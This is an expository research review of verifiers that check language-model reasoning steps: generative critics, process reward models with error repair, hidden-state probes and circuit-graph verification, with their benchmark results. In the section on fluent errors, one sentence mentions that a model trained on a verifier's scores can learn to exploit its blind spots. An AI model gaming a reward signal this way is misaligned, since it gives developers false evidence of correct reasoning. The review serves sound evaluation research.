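An ordinary process reward model gives a number and no explanation. A generative verifier writes a critique of each step before its verdict, so it can redo a calculation or try an example. The simplest version is a general-purpose reasoning model prompted to check a solution.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, found that the models of the time were unreliable at checking solutions. They tested several on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave no usable verdict in 13% to 19% of cases, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version gave none in more than half. Some models repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens, and others solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution. Scores also varied widely with the prompt. On the Omni-MATH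 problems, QwQ-32B-Preview scored from 36.6 to 69.0, depending on whether it had to judge every step, find the first bad one or judge the solution as a whole.

ThinkPRM needs very little training data. The researchers had QwQ-32B-Preview write critiques of solutions from PRM800K and kept a critique only if its verdict on every step matched the human label. They also discarded critiques that were badly formatted or very long. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, which cover about 8,000 step labels and average 1,037 tokens each. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on them took an hour and a half on a single GPU. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary process reward model from the same base model on all 712,000 labels in the PRM800K training set.

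ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher than that model. The training raised the 14-billion-parameter model from 72.8 to 87.3 on the OlympiadBench problems and from 67.8 to 85.7 on Omni-MATH. These scores are for yes-or-no verdicts on whole solutions, so they can't be compared with the usual ProcessBench scores, which measure whether the verifier locates the error.

Part of the gain came from teaching the models to finish. The smallest model went from 5.0 to 76.3 on OlympiadBench while its share of unusable outputs fell from 51% to 1%. But this doesn't explain the whole gain, because QwQ-32B-Preview improved from 50.6 to 73.1 while its unusable outputs rose from 8% to 15%. Step labels were also essential for filtering. When the team kept critiques whose last verdict matched the final answer's correctness, ignoring the other steps, they had nearly twice as much data but got a much worse verifier.

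To score a solution, Khalifa and colleagues let ThinkPRM write its critique, add the question of whether the solution is correct, and compute

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Averaging the scores of several ThinkPRM critiques helped in some tests. However, the scores tend to be close to 0 or 1, so they are a poor measure of how doubtful a solution is. Mistakes can also spread within a critique, because ThinkPRM is more likely to call a step wrong after it has called an earlier one wrong.

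### Modelling how errors persist and get repaired

The standard loss treats each point in a trace as a separate classification. Some newer process reward models link the points, but they treat everything after the first error as invalid. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow for recovery. At each point the reasoning is either valid or contains an unresolved error. The model predicts a break probability αₜ, that step t makes valid reasoning invalid, and a repair probability βₜ, that it resolves an existing error. The probability pₜ that the reasoning is valid after step t is

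pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)βₜ, with p₀ = 1

The pencil trace shows how this works, again with invented probabilities:

| Step | Break | Repair | Probability that the reasoning is now valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 3 × 12 = 36 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 2. 36 − 8 = 26 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3. 26 / 2 = 13 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 4. Recheck: 28, so 14 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Step 3 gets a low score because it continues from a false result, even though it is locally valid. Step 4 gets a high score, though a method that counts every step after the first error as wrong would reject it. The score therefore measures whether the current line of reasoning is sound, rather than local validity or continuation value.

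This structure also lets the model learn from solutions that have only an outcome label. The label applies to the final state, and training carries its effect back through the earlier break and repair probabilities. Gan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a fifth of PRM800K and three times as many outcome-labelled solutions. It scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 58.3 from step labels alone and 56.2 from outcome labels alone. When they stopped the outcome labels from influencing earlier steps, the score fell to 61.8.

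Fixing the repair probability at zero lowered the ProcessBench score by only 1.3 points, as expected, since the benchmark tests only whether a verifier finds the first error. The drop was 3.3 points in beam search, where a verifier repeatedly scores unfinished solutions and keeps the most promising ones. The evidence that the model recognises repairs is less direct. Human-labelled examples are scarce because the PRM800K annotators stopped at the first error, so the researchers used another language model to label about 10,000 pairs of steps. Repair scores were generally higher for the pairs it labelled as repairs.

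### What the benchmarks measure, and the scores of 2026

A verifier tested on ProcessBench must name the first wrong step or state that there is none. The benchmark records two accuracies: a, the share of error-free solutions that the verifier accepts, and b, the share of faulty solutions in which it names exactly the right step. The score, called F1, is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of error-free solutions a verifier accepts and the share of first errors it locates, so a verifier that accepts everything scores zero. On the Omni-MATH problems, Qwen3-8B with a carefully worded prompt accepted 75.5% of the error-free solutions and located 58.6% of the first errors, for an F1 of 66.0. Hard2Verify uses the same scoring on problems from recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. PRMBench covers more than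 the first error and sorts faults into finer types, such as redundant steps and circular arguments.

The table gives F1 scores from 2026. All but the last row come from experiments by Zhou and colleagues. The ProcessBench figures are averages over its four sets of problems. On Hard2Verify, the two Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.7 | 17.7 |
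| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned prompt | 69.9 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, adjusted hidden states | 72.3 | 33.4 |
| FARE-20B, fine-tuned to evaluate | not tested | 41.5 |
| FARE-20B, adjusted hidden states | not tested | 51.1 |
| Process reward model of Gan and colleagues, 4B | 65.8 | not tested |

The best of these scores are 72.3 on ProcessBench and 51.1 on Hard2Verify. Neither group tested a frontier model, so the strongest critics of 2026 may well do better. General-purpose models have improved so quickly as critics that a specialised verifier can become obsolete within a model generation or two. In the table, Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a critic, beats two older models about nine times its size. In earlier tests on Hard2Verify, which Zhou and colleagues cite, Qwen3 models also outperformed the much larger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B,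 which Alibaba had trained specifically to score steps.

### Fluent errors that verifiers accept

Generative verifiers tend to be too lenient. On Hard2Verify, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 88.1% of the error-free solutions but located the first error in only 4.4% of the faulty ones. The best verifier in the table, FARE-20B with adjusted hidden states, located the first error in only 37.3%.

Writing a critique doesn't ensure that the verifier checks the step. One solution to a word problem simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. Qwen3-8B repeated this result in its critique without redoing the calculation, and accepted it. A critique can also contain the right objections and still end in the wrong verdict. In a test by Khalifa and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation noted that a geometry solution didn't explain a symmetry argument and that a quadrilateral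 might not have the property the solution relied on. It then passed the solution "with some reservations".

Zhou and colleagues suspected that the verifier leans towards a verdict before it writes the paragraph about a step. They had it check each faulty solution 16 times and kept the solutions on which it sometimes accepted the wrong step and sometimes caught it. They recorded the hidden state at the blank line just before the relevant paragraph, and subtracted the average state before acceptances from the average before correct rejections. Adding a scaled version of this difference to the hidden states at blank lines in new critiques made Qwen3-8B stricter. At the best setting they tried, it wrongly accepted a third fewer faulty solutions on the MATH part of ProcessBench. The text of its critiques also changed. In the example above, the verifier now worked out x + 59 and rejected the step.

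So the state before the paragraph influences what the verifier writes next, which a probe alone couldn't have shown. But a stricter verifier also rejects sound solutions more often. The researchers therefore trained a small classifier on the verifier's hidden states to estimate whether the solution is correct, and used it to decide whether to make the verifier stricter or more lenient. This method produced the "adjusted hidden states" rows in the table. It still checks only the output of the model that wrote the solution, since all the hidden states belong to the verifier.

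A verifier's blind spots matter even more if developers train a model directly on its scores. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that the model can then learn to exploit those blind spots.

### Right answers, wrong steps

Best-of-N selection is a popular way to test process reward models, but a gain in best-of-N accuracy is weak evidence that a verifier can detect wrong steps. The test measures whether the verifier picks correct answers, even if the steps behind them are wrong. Gan and colleagues trained a version of their model only on outcome labels. It chose correct answers almost as often as the full version (74.2% against 74.4%), but scored 9.6 points lower on ProcessBench, where it had to find the errors.

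*Math-Shepherd* accidentally includes an example of a verifier giving a high score to a wrong step. In a question from a Hungarian school-leaving exam, the first term of an arithmetic sequence is 18, and the first six terms have the same sum as the first seven. The paper presents a solution that its verifier correctly ranked above one with a wrong answer. The second step of that solution gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, where d is the difference between neighbouring terms. The correct sum is 108 + 15d, but the verifier gave the step a score of 0.85. The solution still reaches the right difference, −3, and the right final answer, −18, so it counts as a success in best-of-N selection.

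### Other subjects and other writers

Process reward models have been trained mostly on mathematics, and their accuracy often drops elsewhere. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) recounts that in the first ProcessBench tests, they generalised poorly even to mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and prompted critics did better. Khalifa and colleagues tested mathematics-trained verifiers on 86 doctoral-level physics questions and 200 programming problems. ThinkPRM beat the ordinary process reward model by 8 percentage points in physics and 4.5 in programming, but the samples were small, so these differences amount to about seven questions and nine problems. Qwen's process reward model also struggled on the programming problems. Training ThinkPRM on 65,000 mathematical critiques instead of 1,000 improved its results in mathematics but worsened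 them in other subjects.

One response is to train a verifier for each field. *BioPRM* (2026) does this for laboratory protocols in biology and lists earlier process reward models for science and medicine. Each verifier needs labelled steps from its own field, so the labelling problem recurs in fields where answers may be harder to check automatically.

A verifier that reads text can accept solutions from any model, but its accuracy may also drop when a different model writes them. Gan and colleagues trained a standard process reward model on PRM800K and had it choose among solutions by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its choices were right 46.0% of the time, compared with 51.6% for a single solution taken without selection. Their own model reached 63.3% with solutions from the same Qwen3 model, so it was possible to choose better among them. Wang and colleagues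 had seen a similar failure when small reward models judged solutions by a much larger model and selected worse answers than majority voting did.

### The cost of checking

Zhou and colleagues estimate the number of operations in a check as twice the number of active parameters times the number of tokens processed. With the tuned prompt, Qwen3-8B processes roughly 1,300 tokens per ProcessBench solution, which takes about 21 trillion operations. In thinking mode on Hard2Verify, a check takes about 70 trillion. Repeating it eight times and taking a majority vote takes 545 trillion operations and raises F1 only from 29.1 to 31.2. Adjusting the hidden states gives an F1 of 33.4 with 78 trillion operations.

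By the same formula, a process reward model of that size would need about 8 trillion operations to read a 500-token solution once. It also avoids the delay of writing a critique token by token. A probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the solution can take even less compute, because that model has already computed them.

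## Probes on internal states as step verifiers

A probe can replace a process reward model only if it finds wrong steps about as well as that model does. Ni and colleagues tested whether probes can do this in *ReProbe*, which builds on earlier probes that detect true statements and correct answers.

### From true statements to intermediate answers

For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They fed the sentences to two language models of about 7 billion parameters, Meta's OPT and Llama 2, and trained a small neural network on each model's hidden states for five of the topics. On the remaining topic, the network classified 71% of the sentences correctly with OPT and 83% with Llama 2, compared with about 50% for guessing. When OPT itself was shown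 a few labelled examples and asked about a new sentence, it was right only 54% of the time. The same kind of classifier also reached only 54% on the sentence embeddings of BERT, a smaller language model.

A model can write a sentence that its own hidden states indicate is false, partly because it generates each token before it has the rest of the sentence. For example, "Pluto is the smallest" is a likely opening because Pluto was once the smallest planet, but few true endings remain after it. The hidden states may reflect the problem only after those words are written. If the same happens in reasoning, the hidden states at the end of a step should reveal more about an error than the states before the step.

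Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive Dissonance* that probes can do better on some inputs and direct questions to the model on others, and that combining the two can improve accuracy.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) probed reasoning traces instead of statements. Reasoning models often reach an answer, recheck it and try another route, so one trace can contain several intermediate answers. The researchers cut traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and merged any piece without an answer into a neighbouring piece that had one. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted each answer and compared it with the reference answer. The probe used the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each piece to predict whether that piece's answer was correct.

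For DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Many of the best probes were linear. The scores were well calibrated, meaning that roughly 80% of the answers scored at about 0.8 were correct. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 across models and datasets. But the probes transferred unevenly. One trained on GSM8K reached an AUROC of only 0.56 on the logic puzzles, close to chance, while one trained on the puzzles reached 0.77 on GSM8K, though with poor calibration.

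The model's internal states carried some information about whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. A tenth of the way through a piece, a probe for the same model on MATH was right about 65% of the time, compared with 79% at best. About 77% of that model's intermediate answers were correct, so always guessing "correct" would have been right about that often.

The probe was still good enough to save computation. Zhang and colleagues stopped the model at the first intermediate answer that scored above a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens and left accuracy unchanged at 88.6%, while 0.85 saved 24% and lowered accuracy to 88.2%. When they instead stopped the model after a fixed number of answers, accuracy was about five points lower for the same number of tokens.

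These results don't show that a probe can find a wrong step. The average length of the pieces ranged from about 270 to 1,800 tokens, depending on the model and dataset, and each piece had a single label for its answer and no labels for its steps.

### How ReProbe scores a step

Ni and colleagues trained their probe on labels for individual steps and tested two sets of inputs. The first contains the attention weights from each token to the five tokens before it, at every layer, and the logits of the most likely next tokens. The second contains the hidden states from all layers. The earlier version of the method, which Ni and colleagues called uncertainty heads, used only inputs of the first kind.

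Either way, the probe turns a step into a score in four stages:

1. A linear projection shrinks the numbers for each token to a vector of 512.
2. One transformer layer with 16 attention heads lets the tokens of the step exchange information.
3. The probe averages the resulting vectors over the step.
4. A two-layer classifier turns the average into the probability that the step is correct.

The probe has fewer than 10 million parameters. It attends to only one step at a time, but the states it receives depend on the problem and all earlier steps.

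The model under study wrote about 32,000 training traces, and either DeepSeek-R1 or the model itself labelled their steps. Self-labelling avoids using a stronger judge, but it still requires problems with known solutions because the model was given the reference answer.

Training on hidden states took about 4 hours on one Nvidia GH200 processor, while training on attention weights and logits took 32 hours because extracting attention weights rules out the fastest implementations of attention. The cost of the labels is less clear, because the paper gives about $200 per model in two places but more than $2,000 for labelling 32,000 traces with DeepSeek-R1 in its limitations section.

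When Ni and colleagues replaced the small transformer with a linear probe that scored each token, the average PR-AUC across eight datasets fell from 0.582 to 0.458. A transformer that scored tokens instead of whole steps reached about 0.52. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) found a similar gap. A linear probe on one layer averaged 59.5 over eight test sets, while a verifier that used the whole trajectory of hidden states averaged 73.1. The simple probes that other studies use as baselines, including the graph study by Zhao and colleagues, may therefore understate how much information the hidden states contain.

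Ni and colleagues also tested which tokens in a step affect the score most. They replaced one token's inputs at a time with the average over the whole trace and measured the change in score. The last token mattered most in about 40% of steps and the first in 12.5%. In 27% of steps the most important token was a full stop. This fits the idea that a model's states reflect an error most clearly once the step is complete.

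### The comparison with process reward models

The main experiment used traces from Qwen3-8B on eight datasets: three in mathematics, three in planning (trips, meetings and calendars) and two in question answering. It used PR-AUC to compare the probe, which was trained only on mathematics, with eight process reward models, the largest about 810 times the probe's size, and with several confidence measures that need no training.

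The table compares the best probe for each model with the process reward model that had the highest overall score. Each pair lists the probe first. The probe for Phi-4 used attention weights and logits, and the others used hidden states.

| Model that wrote the steps | Mathematics | Planning and question answering | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.498 / 0.514 | 0.667 / 0.595 | 0.604 / 0.565 |
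| Phi-4 | 0.300 / 0.373 | 0.538 / 0.535 | 0.448 / 0.474 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode | 0.403 / 0.371 | 0.474 / 0.460 | 0.447 / 0.427 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 0.631 / 0.748 | 0.558 / 0.532 | 0.585 / 0.613 |

The probe outperformed the process reward models overall for two of the four language models and trailed them for the other two. It usually trailed in mathematics, where the process reward models had most of their training, and led elsewhere. For Qwen3-8B, both kinds of verifier scored far above chance, which was 0.129 in mathematics and 0.368 on the other datasets. The best untrained confidence measure, based on token probabilities, reached 0.326 overall, compared with a chance level of 0.278.

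The overall averages depend heavily on the mix of datasets. For Qwen3-8B, three of the eight datasets were planning tasks, and the probe's lead comes mostly from them. The probe averages 0.801 on those tasks, compared with 0.738 for the best process reward model. In question answering, a different process reward model, trained on DeepSeek rollouts, nearly matches the probe, averaging 0.454 to the probe's 0.467.

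For Qwen3-32B, the probe trails overall only because of GSM8K, where it scored 0.535 and the best process reward model scored 0.930. Without GSM8K, the probe would lead overall by 0.592 to 0.568. Even a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.886 on GSM8K, so the errors there were presumably easy to see in the text, yet the probe missed many of them.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. The GSM8K test for Qwen3-8B had 1,056 steps, only about 63 of them wrong, so a gap of 0.03 on that dataset could easily be noise.

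A probe trained on labels from Qwen3-8B itself did better than one trained on labels from DeepSeek-R1, with a PR-AUC of 0.604 against 0.582. This is surprising because DeepSeek-R1 also labeled the test set, and it suggests that the probe did not succeed by learning patterns specific to DeepSeek-R1's labels. The probe on attention weights and logits also did better with more varied training problems, scoring 0.507 with 2,000 questions chosen to be as different as possible and 0.461 with 2,000 similar ones.

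### Choosing answers and guiding a search

Ni and colleagues then used the scores to choose among solutions by Qwen3-8B, ranking each solution by its lowest step score. They compared ten solutions per problem in mathematics and question answering, and five in planning.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 59.8% |
| Best process reward model | 61.5% |
| Best probe | 62.8% |
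| Perfect selection | 72.1% |

Both verifiers missed most of the possible improvement. The probe's lead comes almost entirely from trip planning, where it reached 17.2%, compared with 7.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, one of the two best process reward models. On the other seven datasets, the probe averaged 69.4% and the reward model 69.2%. The probe that was best at selection used attention weights and logits, but it was not the best at finding wrong steps, with a PR-AUC of only 0.551.

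Selecting solutions with the probe gave disappointing results for two other models. With Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, choosing among ten solutions by probe score gave 60.6%, the same as choosing by token probabilities, while the best process reward model reached 63.0%. With Phi-4, choosing by probe score did no better than generating a single solution on either question-answering dataset.

Beam search gave the probe a larger advantage. At each step, the search generated five continuations of each of five partial solutions and kept the best five of the 25. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 76.6% with the best probe and 71.6% with the better of two process reward models. The four versions of the probe, which differed in their inputs and labels, ranged from 70.0% to 76.6%, so those choices mattered about as much as the choice between a probe and a process reward model. On MATH, every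 beam search did worse than the 92.4% that Qwen3-8B achieved by generating one solution without search. But on the undergraduate proofs of ProofNet, the best probe raised accuracy from 74.1% to 95.6%, and the better process reward model raised it to 95.2%. A later section covers a case in which selection with a probe failed.

### Run time

Scoring 500 MATH solutions took the hidden-state probes 13 or 14 seconds, including the time to extract the states. The two strongest process reward models took 34 and 37 seconds, so the probes were about 2.6 times faster, a much smaller gap than the difference in size between the probes and those models. Several other process reward models took more than four minutes. Part of this spread reflects how well each program was written, since one model with 1.5 billion parameters needed over eight minutes and another of the same size needed 17 seconds.

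The probe's advantage should grow with longer traces. In a standard process reward model, attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the trace's length. The probe compares tokens only within a step. For a trace of ten 30-token steps, it makes roughly 9,000 comparisons instead of 90,000.

### Combining the two kinds of verifier

If a probe and a process reward model make different mistakes, using both should help. Ni and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the two scores, using 200 questions:

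p(correct) = σ(a · PRM score + b · probe score + c)

where training sets the numbers a, b and c. The combination improved PR-AUC on all three mathematics datasets:

| Verifier | MATH | GSM8K | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0.529 | 0.594 | 0.260 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 0.586 | 0.613 | 0.301 |
| The same PRM with the probe | 0.613 | 0.674 | 0.318 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.531 | 0.702 | 0.310 |
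| The same PRM with the probe | 0.573 | 0.710 | 0.327 |

The paper describes this probe as trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels, but its scores match those of the self-labelled version in the main results. Both versions take attention weights and logits as inputs.

Ni and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the probe measures the model's confidence while the process reward model adds outside knowledge. That may be right, but averaging two imperfect verifiers often helps even when both use the same kind of information. They did not combine two process reward models for comparison, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the probe's access to internal states. The logits could also account for some of the gain.

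The probe can also save computation by scoring every step, so that the process reward model checks only the steps that look suspicious. On MATH, this skipped 56% of the calls to the process reward model and matched the PR-AUC of 0.585 it achieved alone. Sending it more steps raised the PR-AUC to 0.601. The right cut-off for sending steps depends on the task. The cut-off that worked on MATH lowered the PR-AUC on ProofNet to 0.234, compared with 0.260 for the probe alone and 0.301 for the process reward model alone.

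### How fair the comparison is

The process reward models scored another model's solutions, often outside mathematics, while the probe was trained on 32,000 traces by the same model it was tested on, in the same one-line format. Ni and colleagues took their problems from PRM800K to make the training questions similar, but the training solutions still came from different models. A text-reading verifier trained on the same 32,000 traces might have done much better than the process reward models. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the probe's success comes from the internal states and how much from better-matched training data.

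The definition of a wrong step also favours the probe. The AI judge that labelled the test data for Qwen3-8B was given the same instructions as the judges that labelled the training data, which also included looking for redundant steps. The probe could learn this standard, while the process reward models had learned different standards.

Two of the datasets outside mathematics, the question-answering sets ScienceQA and StrategyQA, were not completely new to the probe. The researchers trained the probe for five passes over the data and chose which version to keep partly by its results on 200 samples from GSM8K, ScienceQA and StrategyQA. The planning results do not have this problem, and they show the probe's clearest lead.

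One input set includes logits, which count as output here. The hidden-state version has the same problem, because the final hidden state determines the probability of every possible next token. The untrained confidence measures did poorly, but a probe trained only on token probabilities could do better, and Ni and colleagues did not include one. Their results show that a trained probe can extract a useful signal, but they don't show how deep inside the model that signal lies.

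Comparing the sizes of probes and process reward models can also be misleading, because a probe with 10 million parameters relies on the hidden states of a model with 8 billion. The probe adds little computation to running that model, but it can't do the work of a process reward model without it.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was a strong baseline among verifiers that only output scores. It still had the best overall ProcessBench result in a September 2026 comparison by Gan and colleagues. But the experiments included no generative verifier. *GPRM* (2026) describes a recent one, which writes an analysis before labelling each step. The analysis covers whether the step is correct, whether later steps use it sensibly, and whether it still helps to solve the problem. Such a verifier might find more errors than a probe, but it would need much more compute. It also needs the rest of the trace to label a step,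 whereas a probe can score the step as soon as the model has written it.

### Learning from final answers only

The Hidden-State Reward Model, from August 2026, uses even less information than ReProbe. It takes one hidden state per step, from the last layer at the token just before the step boundary. A two-layer transformer processes these states in order, and the verifier averages the results into a single score for the whole trace, so it can choose between solutions but does not identify which step is wrong.

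It learns from outcome labels. For each training problem, the model under study wrote 64 solutions. The verifier, with about 2 million parameters, learned to score the correct ones higher by minimising the average of

log(1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

over all pairs, where s₁ is the score of a correct solution and s₂ that of an incorrect one. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the correct solution leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Two correct solutions never compete with each other. Problems where all 64 solutions were right, or all were wrong, provide no pairs and drop out of the training.

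*HSRM* reports results for four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on four math benchmarks. When choosing among eight solutions, its verifier matched or beat a text-only verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of the 16 settings. It also beat the text-only verifier in all six comparisons with Llama models, by 3.1 to 8.1 percentage points. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM remained better on the harder benchmarks, especially the AIME competition problems.

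The text-only verifier was a weak baseline because it had only two transformer layers, while the hidden states came from a language model that had already learned to process mathematical text. A further test on GSM8K has the same limitation. Its text-only verifier was about the same size as the hidden-state verifier and had no earlier training on language. It had an AUROC of 0.519, barely above chance, compared with 0.714 for the hidden-state verifier. The results show that a large model's representations are useful for verification, but not that they must come from the model that wrote the solution.

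Simple selection rules did almost as well as the hidden-state verifier. The researchers tried rules such as picking the shortest solution or the one with the highest total probability. They compared the verifier with the best rule in each setting, which favors the rules because nobody would know in advance which one to use. The verifier won in 12 settings, tied in two and lost in two. Its largest lead was 2.4 points, and in most settings the difference was less than one point.

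High average accuracy can also hide how poorly a verifier tells right solutions from wrong ones. With Qwen3-14B on MATH problems, the verifier's choices were correct 87.9% of the time. But when the eight solutions to a problem included both right and wrong answers, its AUROC was only 0.537, so most of the accuracy came from the model that wrote the solutions.

In thinking mode, the verifier did better when it used only the states from the final answer section and left out those from the thinking. Its AUROC on MATH rose from 0.669 to 0.736 with Qwen3-1.7B, and from 0.672 to 0.884 with Qwen3-4B. *HSRM* suggests that a state during the thinking may reflect a mistake that the model later corrects. Such a state makes the final answer harder to predict, but a verifier that looks for wrong steps would need the information about that mistake.

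## Verification from the graph of a model's computation

A probe can flag a suspicious step, but its score doesn't show what went wrong inside the model. Zhao and colleagues at Meta developed Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) to get closer to the cause. CRV rebuilds the model's computation as a graph of interpretable parts and uses measurements of the graph to judge the step. It is intended for developers who have full access to a model and want to debug its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues released the paper in October 2025 and revised it in February 2026.

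### Replacing feed-forward blocks with transcoders

A single number in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning, because each concept is spread over many numbers and each number takes part in many concepts. A transcoder gets around this by redoing the work of one feed-forward block with a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, write it as

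f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

m̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x is the vector that enters the block, f is the list of feature activations, and m̂ is the transcoder's estimate of the block's true output, m. The function σ sets most activations to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to bring m̂ close to m. Sparse autoencoders, a better-known tool, have the same form but are trained to reconstruct their own input, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out. A transcoder estimates the block's output instead, so it can replace the block.

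Zhao and colleagues trained one transcoder for each of the 32 feed-forward blocks in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps only the 128 largest activations for each token. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing. For example, one feature in the last layer was strongly associated with multiplication. Training used 10 billion tokens of text and 32 Nvidia H200 processors. Each transcoder's input and output vectors have 4,096 numbers, so the 32 transcoders together contain about 34 billion weights, more than four times as many as the model.

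The imitation is never perfect, so the graph also has "error nodes", which hold the difference m − m̂ for each layer and token. These nodes measure how much of the computation the transcoders fail to explain, and have nothing to do with reasoning errors.

### Building and pruning the graph

CRV builds a separate attribution graph for each step. Its nodes are the tokens of the text so far, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. Zhao and colleagues allowed up to ten next tokens and 4,096 features per graph. An edge from node s to node t measures how much s contributed to t:

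A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s → t) is the effect on t of one unit of that activation. To calculate w, the method holds the attention weights and the rescaling factors fixed at the values they had when the model ran. With those fixed and the transcoders in place, the contributions to a node simply add up. In an invented example, a multiplication feature receives 2.4 from a feature for the "×" sign (activation 4, weight 0.6), 0.9 from a feature for the number before it, and −0.3 from an addition feature. Its total input is 3.0, and the graph records where each part came from.

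Most nodes hardly affect the next token. CRV ranks the nodes by their total influence on that token, along all paths, and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of the influence. If five nodes had 45%, 25%, 12%, 10% and 8%, CRV would keep the first three.

By default, CRV builds the graph at the last token of the step, where the model is predicting what follows the step, such as a line break. The graph therefore shows what influenced that prediction, and it includes the calculation inside the step only where that calculation still affects the prediction.

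### From a graph to a verdict

The graphs differ in size, so CRV reduces each one to a fixed list of numbers, about 55 for this model. They fall into three families:

- Global statistics include the number of active features before and after pruning, the probability of the most likely next token, and the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the model is undecided.
- Node statistics describe how strongly the features are active, how much influence the nodes have, how much of it belongs to error nodes, and how many of the remaining features lie in each layer.
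- Topological statistics describe the connections. They include the number and strength of the edges, whether the graph falls into separate pieces, how central its busiest nodes are, and the length of the shortest path from an input token to a predicted token.

Density, one of the topological statistics, is the share of possible edges that exist. A graph with 100 nodes has 9,900 possible directed edges, so 990 edges give a density of 0.1. Zhao and colleagues expected a sparse or fragmented graph to mean that information had not flowed properly. They also suspected that a long path from the input might mean the model was ignoring the problem.

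A gradient boosting classifier turns the list into a score. It builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting part of the earlier trees' error, and adds up their outputs. Like a probe, it learns from labelled steps.

### How well it detects wrong steps

The experiments covered three tasks: evaluating Boolean expressions, evaluating arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and solving GSM8K word problems. The Boolean and arithmetic expressions had 3, 5, 7 or 10 operators. Zhao and colleagues labelled the steps and dropped every step after the first error in a solution, which left 126,624 Boolean steps, 155,434 arithmetic steps and 8,737 GSM8K steps.

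The researchers compared CRV with ten other methods. Five used only the logits, and five used hidden states, including two trained probes. Each pair below gives CRV's result, then the best result among the other ten on that measure.

| Task | Wrong steps | AUROC | PR-AUC | False positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.759 / 0.588 | 0.010 / 0.004 | 79% / 88% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 / 0.765 | 0.289 / 0.056 | 37% / 63% |
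| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.702 / 0.626 | 0.143 / 0.108 | 80% / 86% |

CRV outperformed every baseline on every measure. The baseline with the best AUROC was the probability of the most likely token on the Boolean task, and an "energy" score, which reflects the overall size of the logits, on the other two. CRV's lead in AUROC was larger on the Boolean and arithmetic tasks than on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues suggest that correct algorithmic steps produce very consistent graphs, so errors stand out more than they do in the varied language of word problems.

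CRV has an AUROC of 0.76 on Boolean steps, but it raises many false alarms when set to catch 95% of the errors. Of 10,000 Boolean steps, about 20 are wrong. To catch 19 of them, CRV must also flag 79% of the correct steps, or about 7,900, so someone who checked every flagged step would find one error for every 417 flags. At the same recall, CRV raises about 32 false alarms for each error caught in arithmetic and about 12 on GSM8K.

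The Boolean false positive rate is also uncertain. The test set, 20% of the Boolean data, contains only about 50 wrong steps, so the cut-off for 95% recall depends on the two or three wrong steps that CRV ranks lowest. Training the transcoders further on chat data reduced the rate from 79% to 67%, while the AUROC stayed at 0.76. The AUROC is less uncertain. By a standard approximation, its margin of error with 50 wrong steps is about 0.08 either way, less than half of CRV's lead over the best baseline.

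The choice of classifier also affects the results. On arithmetic, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, raised the PR-AUC from 0.29 to 0.44, while logistic regression lowered it to 0.11. On GSM8K, logistic regression beat gradient boosting on all three measures and reached an AUROC of 0.738, so the graph features may work better there than the main table suggests.

### Which parts of the graph carry the signal

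In the arithmetic task, Zhao and colleagues removed one family of features at a time and retrained the classifier.

| Features used | AUROC | PR-AUC | False positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three families | 0.925 | 0.29 | 37% |
| Without global statistics | 0.896 | 0.24 | 45% |
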